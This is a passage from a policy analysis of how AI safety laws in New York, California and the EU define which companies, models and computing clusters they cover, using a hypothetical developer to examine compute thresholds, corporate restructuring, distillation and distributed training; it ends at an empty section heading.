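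The 2026 law has no equivalent. Elm's lawyers would argue that a court should not restore a clause the legislature left out. The attorney general could respond that the state replaced the whole article to match California's law, so the omission may not reflect a decision about buyers in particular. Even if that is right, the definition covers only a person who has trained a model or begun to, and Elm has done neither. The current text is weaker against an outright sale to an independent buyer than against any of Alder's other options.

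### Would everyone notice?

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the objection that a developer could restructure itself to evade a company-based law, for example by creating several companies and dividing its research spending among them so that none reaches the threshold. They reply that other areas of law already have techniques for handling such schemes. They argue that these techniques might work even better for AI, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be particularly obvious.

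An obvious restructuring does have drawbacks. If a famous developer announced that none of its subsidiaries had trained a frontier model, rivals and journalists would ask how, and legislators could respond. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a second version of the law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, require independent audits and potentially limit AI companies' computing resources. Legislators would have more reason to pass it if a developer had publicly exploited a gap in the first law.

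But a regulator can't penalise a lawful arrangement, even one it has noticed. Alder could announce its sale to Elm in a press release, and Elm would still have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument also applies only to bad-faith evasion, but many reorganisations with a sound business purpose take a company outside the law too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply therefore depends heavily on the legal techniques, and more so under their own sample trigger than under New York's law. The sample covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion and does not mention affiliates. A group that spent $1.2 billion, split equally between two subsidiaries, would fall outside its literal wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan say elsewhere that the law may need to treat closely related companies together, so they would presumably want a court or a better-drafted statute to count the two subsidiaries'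 spending together.

### Doctrines that reach a debt and doctrines that reach a duty

Veil piercing is an exception to the rule that owners do not have to pay their company's debts. New York's highest court set out the usual test in *Morris v. New York State Department of Taxation and Finance* (1993). The owner must have completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the person suing.

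This test is hard to meet. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case about a man injured by a taxi. He alleged that Carlton had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The court held that splitting a business into small companies was not a wrong in itself and that the complaint did not justify making Carlton personally liable, although it let the man amend his complaint.

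Holding a sister company liable is harder still. Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law*, a law firm's note, explains that liability normally passes from the indebted company up to its owner, and only then down to another company with the same owner, and that each step needs its own justification. The note concludes from *Mortimer v. McCool*, a Pennsylvania case, that coordination between businesses is not enough to make one liable for another's debts. Many groups, including Alder, share staff and strategy for proper reasons.

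Veil piercing could help New York collect a fine. Alder Research sells nothing to outsiders, so it might have no money to pay, and the attorney general could ask a court to make Alder Holdings pay instead. But there would be no fine to collect if a joint training run left both Alder Research and Cedar outside the definition of a frontier developer, because neither would have broken the law.

The strongest authority for a wider approach is the Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). Federal law at the time required shareholders of a failed national bank to contribute extra money. Investors had exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company, which could not pay. The court made the investors contribute because placing a company between them and the bank could not defeat the statute's purpose, even if nobody had intended that result. New York could argue that Alder's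 structure similarly defeats the purpose of its AI law. But *Anderson* still concerned a duty to pay, and the court knew how much each investor owed. It did not have to decide which of several companies should test a model or write a safety framework.

In a bankruptcy, substantive consolidation lets a court pool the assets and debts of several companies so that all their creditors have claims on one fund. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *In re Owens Corning* (2005), in which a federal appeals court refused to do this. The court required proof either that the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly before the bankruptcy that creditors treated them as one, or that their assets and debts were so mixed afterwards that separating them would hurt every creditor. Consolidation could affect how much New York recovered from a bankrupt developer, but it could not make a solvent company count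 as a frontier developer under the law.

The integrated-enterprise test comes much closer to what an AI regulator needs. American labour law uses it to decide whether several companies are one employer, based on interrelated operations, common management, common ownership and central control of labour relations. In the 1965 case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the Supreme Court applied it to a group of radio stations. The National Labor Relations Board took jurisdiction over broadcasters only if they had at least $100,000 in annual revenue, and the court counted the stations' revenue together. The court was therefore using the test to decide whether a regulator had authority over a business, which didn't require anyone to owe a debt first.

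A similar test would probably treat Alder Research, Alder IP, Alder Hosting and Alder Apps as one enterprise, but it would do little to bring in an independent buyer such as Elm. The test comes from labour law, so a New York court would need some basis in the AI statute for borrowing it, which the phrase "acting in concert" might provide. Banking law's common-control tests can also impose duties directly on a parent company, but they rest on banking statutes written for that purpose.

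The 2025 print had its own version of veil piercing. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if the affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure could frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. This provision would have been easier to use than the general doctrine because the state would not have had to prove complete domination. But it was in the section on penalties and still depended on a violation by somebody the law covered.

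The current law also omits this clause, but it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for any harm. That right could matter in a dispute between a developer and a company that bought or modified its model.

### OpenAI, xAI and Inflection

AI companies have already reorganised in ways that pose these questions, for reasons including raising capital, combining businesses and hiring researchers. None of the following examples is evidence that a company was trying to avoid regulation.

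In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. That power appears to make it an affiliate under New York's wording, whereas Microsoft's slightly larger stake would not by itself make Microsoft one. The recapitalisation did not affect whether OpenAI would count as large, because its own revenue is far above $500 million.

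The recapitalisation does expose a weakness in New York's ownership disclosures. On those figures, OpenAI would have to name both shareholders while it remained private, but neither once it went public. It could then leave the Foundation out of its disclosure statement even though the Foundation still chose the whole board.

xAI, the developer of Grok, grew by merger. It combined with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. These deals brought more revenue and more businesses into the same corporate group as a frontier developer, the opposite of what Alder would achieve by selling Apps. Under New York's affiliate test, they probably changed little, since Elon Musk already controlled all three companies and an individual can be the common controller. A law that examined one company at a time might have produced a different answer after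 each merger.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI start-up, is the hardest of these for a company-based law to handle. In March 2024, before any of the state laws existed, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. It did not buy the company, which continued under new management. Later that year, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

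The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger. British merger law defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, so the authority could look at where the team and its know-how had gone. It then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial reduction in competition.

Under New York's definition, frontier developer status does not move with a team in this way. If a start-up had trained a frontier model before such a deal, it would remain a frontier developer even if it had hardly any researchers left. The company that hired its researchers would not become a frontier developer until it started its own frontier training run. If the team kept working at the frontier, that might take only a few months.

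The revenue test could leave a longer gap. If the researchers moved to a company as large as Microsoft, its existing revenue would make it a large frontier developer as soon as the new run began. But a new independent company could train frontier models with the same people and methods and owe only the lighter duties until it met the revenue test.

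## What does a law that regulates the model cover, and where does one model end?

A law that regulates the model would impose its full duties on a start-up as soon as it trained a model that met the law's test, even if the start-up had no revenue. The law would miss the company-wide risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, such as the theft of training methods. It would also have to define which models matter enough to regulate and when two files of weights count as the same model.

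### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and for years it was also a fair guide to a model's ability. Researchers found that language models improved predictably as developers added weights, data and computation, a pattern known as scaling laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that training compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, so a law needs only one threshold. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

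The EU AI Act's rules for models use this measure at two levels. Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The figure is a guide, so a model that took 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

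The second level is 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Alder's flagship, at 2×10^26 operations, is at 20 times this level, and its smaller model, at 4×10^25, is at four times. Only the flagship is above the 10^26 level in the American state laws.

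### How the EU's presumption works

Under EU law, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do once training passes 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Alder's flagship would pass the threshold on the third day of its 48-day run, but Alder would have known this when it planned the run, so the two weeks would start then.

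The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can't rely on safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks that need managing. The duties continue while the Commission considers the request. If the Commission accepts the request, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

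Alder would be unlikely to rebut the presumption for its flagship. It might have a better case for the smaller model if tests showed that it was well behind the best available. The comparison changes over time, because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability. A model could therefore fall behind the frontier and lose the classification even though it could still help someone make a weapon.

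The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks to the test.

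California has less flexibility. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but the final law replaced that power with recommendations to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and under the Act's timetable it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

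### Updates and modifications

Developers change their models constantly. If every change counted as a new model, a provider would have to repeat its paperwork every few weeks. If none did, a provider could rely on an old assessment of a model that had become far more capable.

The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of that same life, whether it happens before or after release. Throughout that life, the provider must keep the documentation up to date and continuously assess systemic risk. This approach would help with one of the gaps in New York's law. If Alder Apps did the final fine-tuning on behalf of Alder Research, the result would still be the same model, so Research could not treat it as somebody else's.

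An unrelated company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes took more than a third as much compute as training the original. The European Commission reasons that a change of this size is likely to alter the model's risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

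For Alder's flagship, a third of the training compute is about 6.7×10^25 operations. Suppose Elm obtains a licence to the flagship and trains it further with 5×10^25 operations. Elm is probably not a provider, even though it has used more compute than Alder used to train its entire smaller model. The rule allows such a large modification because the threshold rises with the original model's training compute. The Commission argues that a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large models more harshly, because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

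If Elm doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3×10^24 operations. This is 20 times lower than the true figure for the flagship, and Elm would be well over it and would become a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

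A series of modifications can also add a lot of compute without any one of them passing the one-third threshold. If three unrelated companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they receive, the total more than doubles. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a stricter rule that adds up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning and counts it once the sum exceeds 15 percent of the original compute.

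They derive that figure from a published scaling law. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and in the data they use, a reduction of about 2 percent is large enough to distinguish from chance. Under the scaling law, a reduction of that size takes 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which then typically took less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, from retraining under another name. They also wanted to spare small developers, since 15 percent of a 10^26 run would cost about $15 million.

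The 15 percent line is less useful now that ordinary post-training can take about that share of a model's training compute, since many ordinary models would fall on each side of it. The line may also miss important changes, because the scaling law describes pretraining and a company can sometimes add a lot of ability with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

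President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model to just below 10^26 operations and then finish the job as fine-tuning. California and New York avoid this problem when the developer does the fine-tuning itself, because they count all of its later training.

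### Distillation

Distillation poses a harder problem because the student model can learn much of what its teacher learned without sharing any of its weights. Pistillo and Villalobos report one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute. They also give examples of larger reductions, including Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

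Alder's smaller model had its own training run of 4×10^25 operations, so it is probably a separate model under the EU's rules and not a later version of the flagship. In the smaller model's total, the European Commission counts any computation that its teacher, the flagship, used to write private training data, including data that the developer throws away. It does not count the computation used to train the flagship.

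Suppose the flagship has a trillion weights and generated five trillion tokens for the smaller model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so this adds 10^25 operations and brings the smaller model's total to 5×10^25. The flagship would have had to generate 30 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^26.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the teacher's training should count too. They point to DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 learned from. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators instead assume that reusing a model saves up to ten times the compute, and adjust the total accordingly.

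| What the total includes | Smaller model's total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 4×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Its own training and the text that the flagship wrote | 5×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Both of these and the flagship's own training, as Casper and colleagues propose | 2.5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Its own training times ten, the most that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest | 4×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

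Both fixes would make the smaller model a frontier model, but both can cover too much. If the teacher's training always counts, a tiny model that runs on a phone becomes a frontier model as soon as it learns anything from the flagship. The tenfold adjustment avoids this for very small models, but it applies the same factor however much the student learned from the teacher. It also rests on experiments that, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, were not designed to measure the compute savings from distillation, and several of them involve models that are now very old.

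Under the American state laws, the choice matters most when the teacher and the student belong to different companies. Alder Research is a frontier developer anyway because it trained the flagship. If Cedar bought access to the flagship and trained a model on its outputs using 4×10^25 operations, Cedar would not be a frontier developer under those laws. In the EU, its model would exceed the 10^25 threshold.

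### Merged models, expanded models and teams of models

Developers can combine two models by averaging their weights, which takes hardly any computation. The European Commission therefore adds up the compute used to train the originals. Two models that each took 6×10^25 operations to train would produce a merged model with a total of 1.2×10^26. If both started as copies of one model, and 5×10^25 of each model's operations went into training it, it would make sense to count that shared training only once, for a total of 7×10^25. The Commission's guidelines don't address this case.

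A developer can also expand a model by adding weights to a trained one and continuing the training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute otherwise needed for a model of the same ability, and they want regulators to allow for the saving. A range that wide is hard to put in a statute. If a developer used 4×10^25 operations to build an expanded model, building an equally able one without expansion would take 5×10^25 operations if the saving were 20 percent and about 1.7×10^26 if it were 76 percent. The same model would be below the American line or well above it, depending on which estimate the regulator chose.

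A developer can avoid a model threshold most directly by using a team of small models. Suppose it trains 20 specialist models with 9×10^24 operations each and writes software that sends every question to the right one. The training takes 1.8×10^26 operations in total, nearly as many as Alder used on the flagship, but no single model has passed even the EU's threshold. The Commission could classify one of the specialists on its own initiative, but each might look unremarkable alone.

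Casper and colleagues count everything a developer spends on a project, which could bring in all 20 models if a regulator treated them as one project. They don't settle where one project ends, but they suggest that policymakers may want to regulate the developer or a whole family of models when the models are very similar. For the 20 specialist models, a test based on the developer's total compute would work better than any definition of a single model.

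### Extra computation at the time of use

A model can often give better answers if it works longer on each question, by writing out more reasoning or trying several solutions and choosing one. None of this computation counts towards the thresholds, because it happens after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about 99 percent of the training computation. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training computation.

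On the first estimate, a model trained with 2×10^24 operations might match Alder's flagship, but an answer that normally costs one cent would then cost one to ten dollars. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but someone who wants help with one cyberattack could easily afford it.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take this computation into account. It is hard to see how a definition of a model could do so, because the amount depends on each user's settings and budget. The same weights could pass the threshold in one use and fall below it in the next. A law could instead keep the threshold unchanged and require the developer to test its model with generous amounts of computation and report the results.

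### Which operations should count?

Even without clever techniques, two honest engineers could report different computation totals for the same model. Casper and colleagues would count whatever a developer spends on computation for the project, except free resources from others and work that only reduces risks to society. The Commission counts computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exclusions.

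| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing private training data, including discarded data | Counts | Counts |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | Excluded | Counts |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Excluded | Counts if part of the project |
| Training another company's open model, used as a starting point | Counts | Excluded |
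| Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Excluded if it adds no capability |

If Cedar published an open model that took 0.9×10^26 operations to train and Alder trained it for another 0.9×10^26, the Commission's method would count 1.8×10^26, while Casper and colleagues would count only Alder's 0.9×10^26. They argue that it is often impossible to find out how much computation went into an open model, and that anyone can use the model anyway. They would make an exception if the same developer had released the open model recently, for example in the previous six months, so that a developer couldn't reset the count by publishing a half-finished model. Their definition of a developer also includes companies in a formal partnership, so it would cover the joint training run that Alder and Cedar might arrange.

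Excluding safety work removes a reason for developers to skimp on it, but it also encourages them to label other work as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Justifying exclusions would be demanding because the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful.

They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the law covering any model that meets either one. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many operations those answers took, but it knows what it paid. A developer that pays thousands of experts to write training data would have high costs but use little compute. Under both proposals, developers could use reasonable estimates. The European Commission allows a margin of 30 percent, so the method of counting can determine which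 side of the 10^25 threshold a model falls on. A provider might honestly report 9.5×10^24 operations for a model that had really taken 1.2×10^25.

### How many models cross the lines?

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, and no known model had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 90 percent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

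If that forecast is right, a fixed threshold would gradually cover many models that are no longer exceptional. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer would need to know how much computing power its rivals had used, and a dangerous model could stop being covered just because someone else trained a bigger one.

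A disclosure from Anthropic suggests that the opposite problem is at least as serious. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that many had used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold depend on such estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a later clarification that the figures include post-training.

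So most of the year's Claude models are probably not frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. This does not exempt Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough for a developer to be covered. Anthropic has not published how much computing each model used, but Vladimir Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

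The line still affects what Anthropic has to do. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the line or cover that model in its safety framework, even if the model is better than an older one above the line. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but it could stop without breaking these rules.

The consequences are greater when a developer has no larger model. If a company can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, a rival with similar methods could do so without meeting the law's definition of a frontier developer. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is less likely to miss such models. But Kaplan's figures don't show how many Claude models were above 10^25, and the same improvements in training will make that threshold less effective too. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match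 a 10^26 model after two years with about 1.1×10^25 operations.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more of the capable models, along with many older and weaker ones. Legislators would also need to lower it again before long.

### Triggers based on capability

A law could define the models it covers by what they can do instead of by how many operations were used to train them. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California bill that was later vetoed, combined the two approaches. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A model that performed that well with less compute would still have been covered. But no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of that year, so developers would have had to compare their models with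 one that may not have existed.

Capability triggers can also discourage testing. If duties begin when a developer finds that its model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can avoid them by not testing for that ability. It also has a reason to make any tests it does run weak, for example by giving the model poor instructions or little time.

The EU's presumption partly solves this problem. A provider above 10^25 operations must meet the duties unless it produces evidence that its model is less capable, so it gains nothing by refusing to test. It still gains from weak tests, since a low score helps its case. Below the threshold, providers have more reason to avoid good tests, because high scores could lead the Commission to classify a model it might otherwise have ignored.

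Another solution is to require tests from everyone above a low threshold and use the results only to decide who has heavier duties. Independent testers would make weak testing less likely. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. That cap would itself be a capability trigger, and a statute would have to say how much human input is enough to avoid it. For example, it is unclear whether a researcher who approves all of the hundred experiments a model proposes has provided enough.

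Pretraining loss could offer a measure between compute and capability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike compute, loss takes account of better training methods. Developers also track it during training anyway, so they could hardly avoid measuring it by declining to test. But loss depends on which text the developer uses, so a law would need a standard sample.

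Kaplan supports sharing such data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss measures the raw model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities by the time customers use them.

### Orders against named models

A government can also skip the general definition and name the models it wants to control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

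A government that regulates models by name can cover a model regardless of how many operations its training took or how much revenue its developer has, and can act on new evidence within days. But a developer can't tell from an order against one model whether its next model will be allowed, unless the government publishes its criteria. Officials also have to learn about each model in time to act, which is easier with a few famous developers than with dozens of small ones.

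An order against a named model also needs its own rule about which versions count as that model. If the order covers only the exact weights, a developer could fine-tune them slightly and release the result under another name. If it covers everything derived from the model, it might include a small distilled model that poses none of the original risk. An order against Alder's flagship would have to state whether Alder Apps could keep serving customers with the smaller model.

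## Can the computing cluster be the regulated unit?

Officials can issue an order against a model only after they learn that it exists. The cluster that trains it exists months earlier and is much harder to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases a system of oversight on this fact. Frontier training needs huge, expensive buildings and a steady supply of advanced chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

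Belfield would add duties in stages, first requiring companies to tell the government about large data centres and planned training runs. Later, auditors would receive anonymised reports on chip use at the largest data centres. One way to check chip use is to send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared training run. A company that refused oversight could lose access to advanced chips, and this penalty works before any model exists.

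There are also few large clusters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a chip roughly as fast as Alder's. Even if all of them were in clusters of 100,000, the world would have only 200 such clusters.

### The American definitions and what became of them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the government to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The order covered clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

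The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their chips to train a large model. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities and pass on the same reports, because a foreign developer could otherwise stay unknown by renting through a reseller.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a lasting version of the reporting duty. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act. It kept the 10^20 threshold but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and no longer required the cluster to be in a single data centre. Companies would have had to report every quarter, and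 covered companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). New York's registration scheme does not require such confirmation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have given cluster operators more to do. It used the order's figures for speed and networking but did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

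The penalties were small. An operator could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, and related violations were capped at $10 million. A developer whose violation caused harm could owe 10 percent of the cost of its training compute, which would be about $28 million for Alder's flagship.

None of these rules is in force. The law California passed a year after the veto of SB 1047 puts no duty on cluster operators. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and BIS had not finalised the reporting rule by then. In a further order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

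### Alder's cluster and the 10^20 line

Alder's whole cluster can perform 1.2×10^20 operations a second, which is above the threshold. Each of its two buildings holds 60,000 chips and can perform 6×10^19, which is below it. Biden's order would have covered the cluster only if the two buildings counted as a "single datacenter", a term section 4.2 did not define. SB 1047 would have counted the buildings together if fast links joined them.

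Suppose Alder cuts the link and trains the flagship in one building. At 40 percent of top speed, the run takes about 96 days instead of 48 and produces the same model. Splitting a cluster therefore slows training without making the model less capable. A seven-week delay matters commercially, but Alder can use the other building for something else. Many models also need less computation than the flagship. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, which one Alder building could perform in 48 days.

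These figures assume that the chips work with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in that format and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. If the same is true of Alder's chips, a single building can perform 1.2×10^20 operations a second in 8-bit format and exceeds the threshold on its own. Biden's order and SB 1047 both referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a format. The 8-bit figure is relevant to training, because DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers.

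American export controls avoid this problem with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Alder chip scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 in 16-bit format and 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 in 8-bit format, so a company gains nothing by choosing one format over the other.

Electricity is another possible measure. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order of July 2025, defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. A utility can measure that without knowing anything about chips. If each of Alder's chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster draws 168 megawatts and each building draws 84, so one building alone would again be below the threshold. Companies have little reason to split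 a project under that order, because qualifying helps them get permits faster, but they would have more reason to if the same definition brought safety duties. As chips became more efficient, companies could also do more computing each year while staying below a fixed power threshold.

### Treaty proposals with much lower limits

Proposals for an international AI treaty set far lower limits, though most limit training compute rather than cluster size. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compare several in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Miotti and Wasil would regulate any model trained with more than 10^21 operations, Bilge would start at 10^23, Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. Bilge would also ban all training above 2.5×10^25 operations, an eighth of the compute used to train Alder's flagship.

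To enforce such a limit through clusters, a government would have to monitor every cluster that could reach the limit in a reasonable time. The table is based on 90 days of training at 40 percent of top speed.

| Limit on training compute | Chips like Alder's needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | One, which needs only 29 days |
| 10^23 | About 32 |
| 10^24 | About 320 |
| 10^25 | About 3,200 |
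| 10^26, as in the American state laws | About 32,000 |

Inspecting clusters would therefore fail to enforce the 10^21 limit, since anyone with one high-end chip could exceed it within a month. Enforcing even the 10^25 limit would require monitoring clusters about 30 times smaller than those covered by Biden's order.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft treaty that would limit clusters directly. It would put any networked set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring, ban training above 10^24 operations and supervise training above 10^22. These thresholds fit together fairly well. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the supervision threshold in about 18 days, but it would need about five years to reach the ban, which is too long to be useful.

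Regulating clusters as small as 16 chips would mean a huge number of places to inspect, because the chips that Epoch AI counts would fill 1.25 million clusters of that size. A hundred owners of 16 chips each could also work together and, if they lost no speed by doing so, reach 10^24 operations in 18 days.

### Training across distant sites

How much speed such a group would lose depends on how often its chips have to exchange results. In the usual method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and after every step the sites average their changes to the weights. For a flagship model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, every site has to send two trillion bytes per step. Doing so in ten seconds requires a link of 1,600 gigabits a second.

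Large companies can afford such links. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that both could work on the same training run. The single-data-centre condition in Biden's order was therefore out of date almost from the start. Alder could put its two buildings in different states, keep each below the threshold, and still finish training its flagship model in little more than 48 days.

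DiLoCo, a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, needs far less communication because each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In their tests with small language models, eight groups of chips did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If that held for Alder's flagship, a link of 3.2 gigabits a second would be enough. The two buildings would then not be one cluster even under SB 1047, which counted machines together only if links of over 100 gigabits a second joined them.

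Nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model can be trained on widely scattered chips. One of the best-known experiments produced INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on chips spread over three continents. It had ten billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Amateurs pooling their chips are therefore not yet a serious rival to a large cluster, but a rich company with its own fibre links already has no need to keep its chips in one place. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would greatly weaken the case for regulating clusters.

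### When do two buildings count as one facility?

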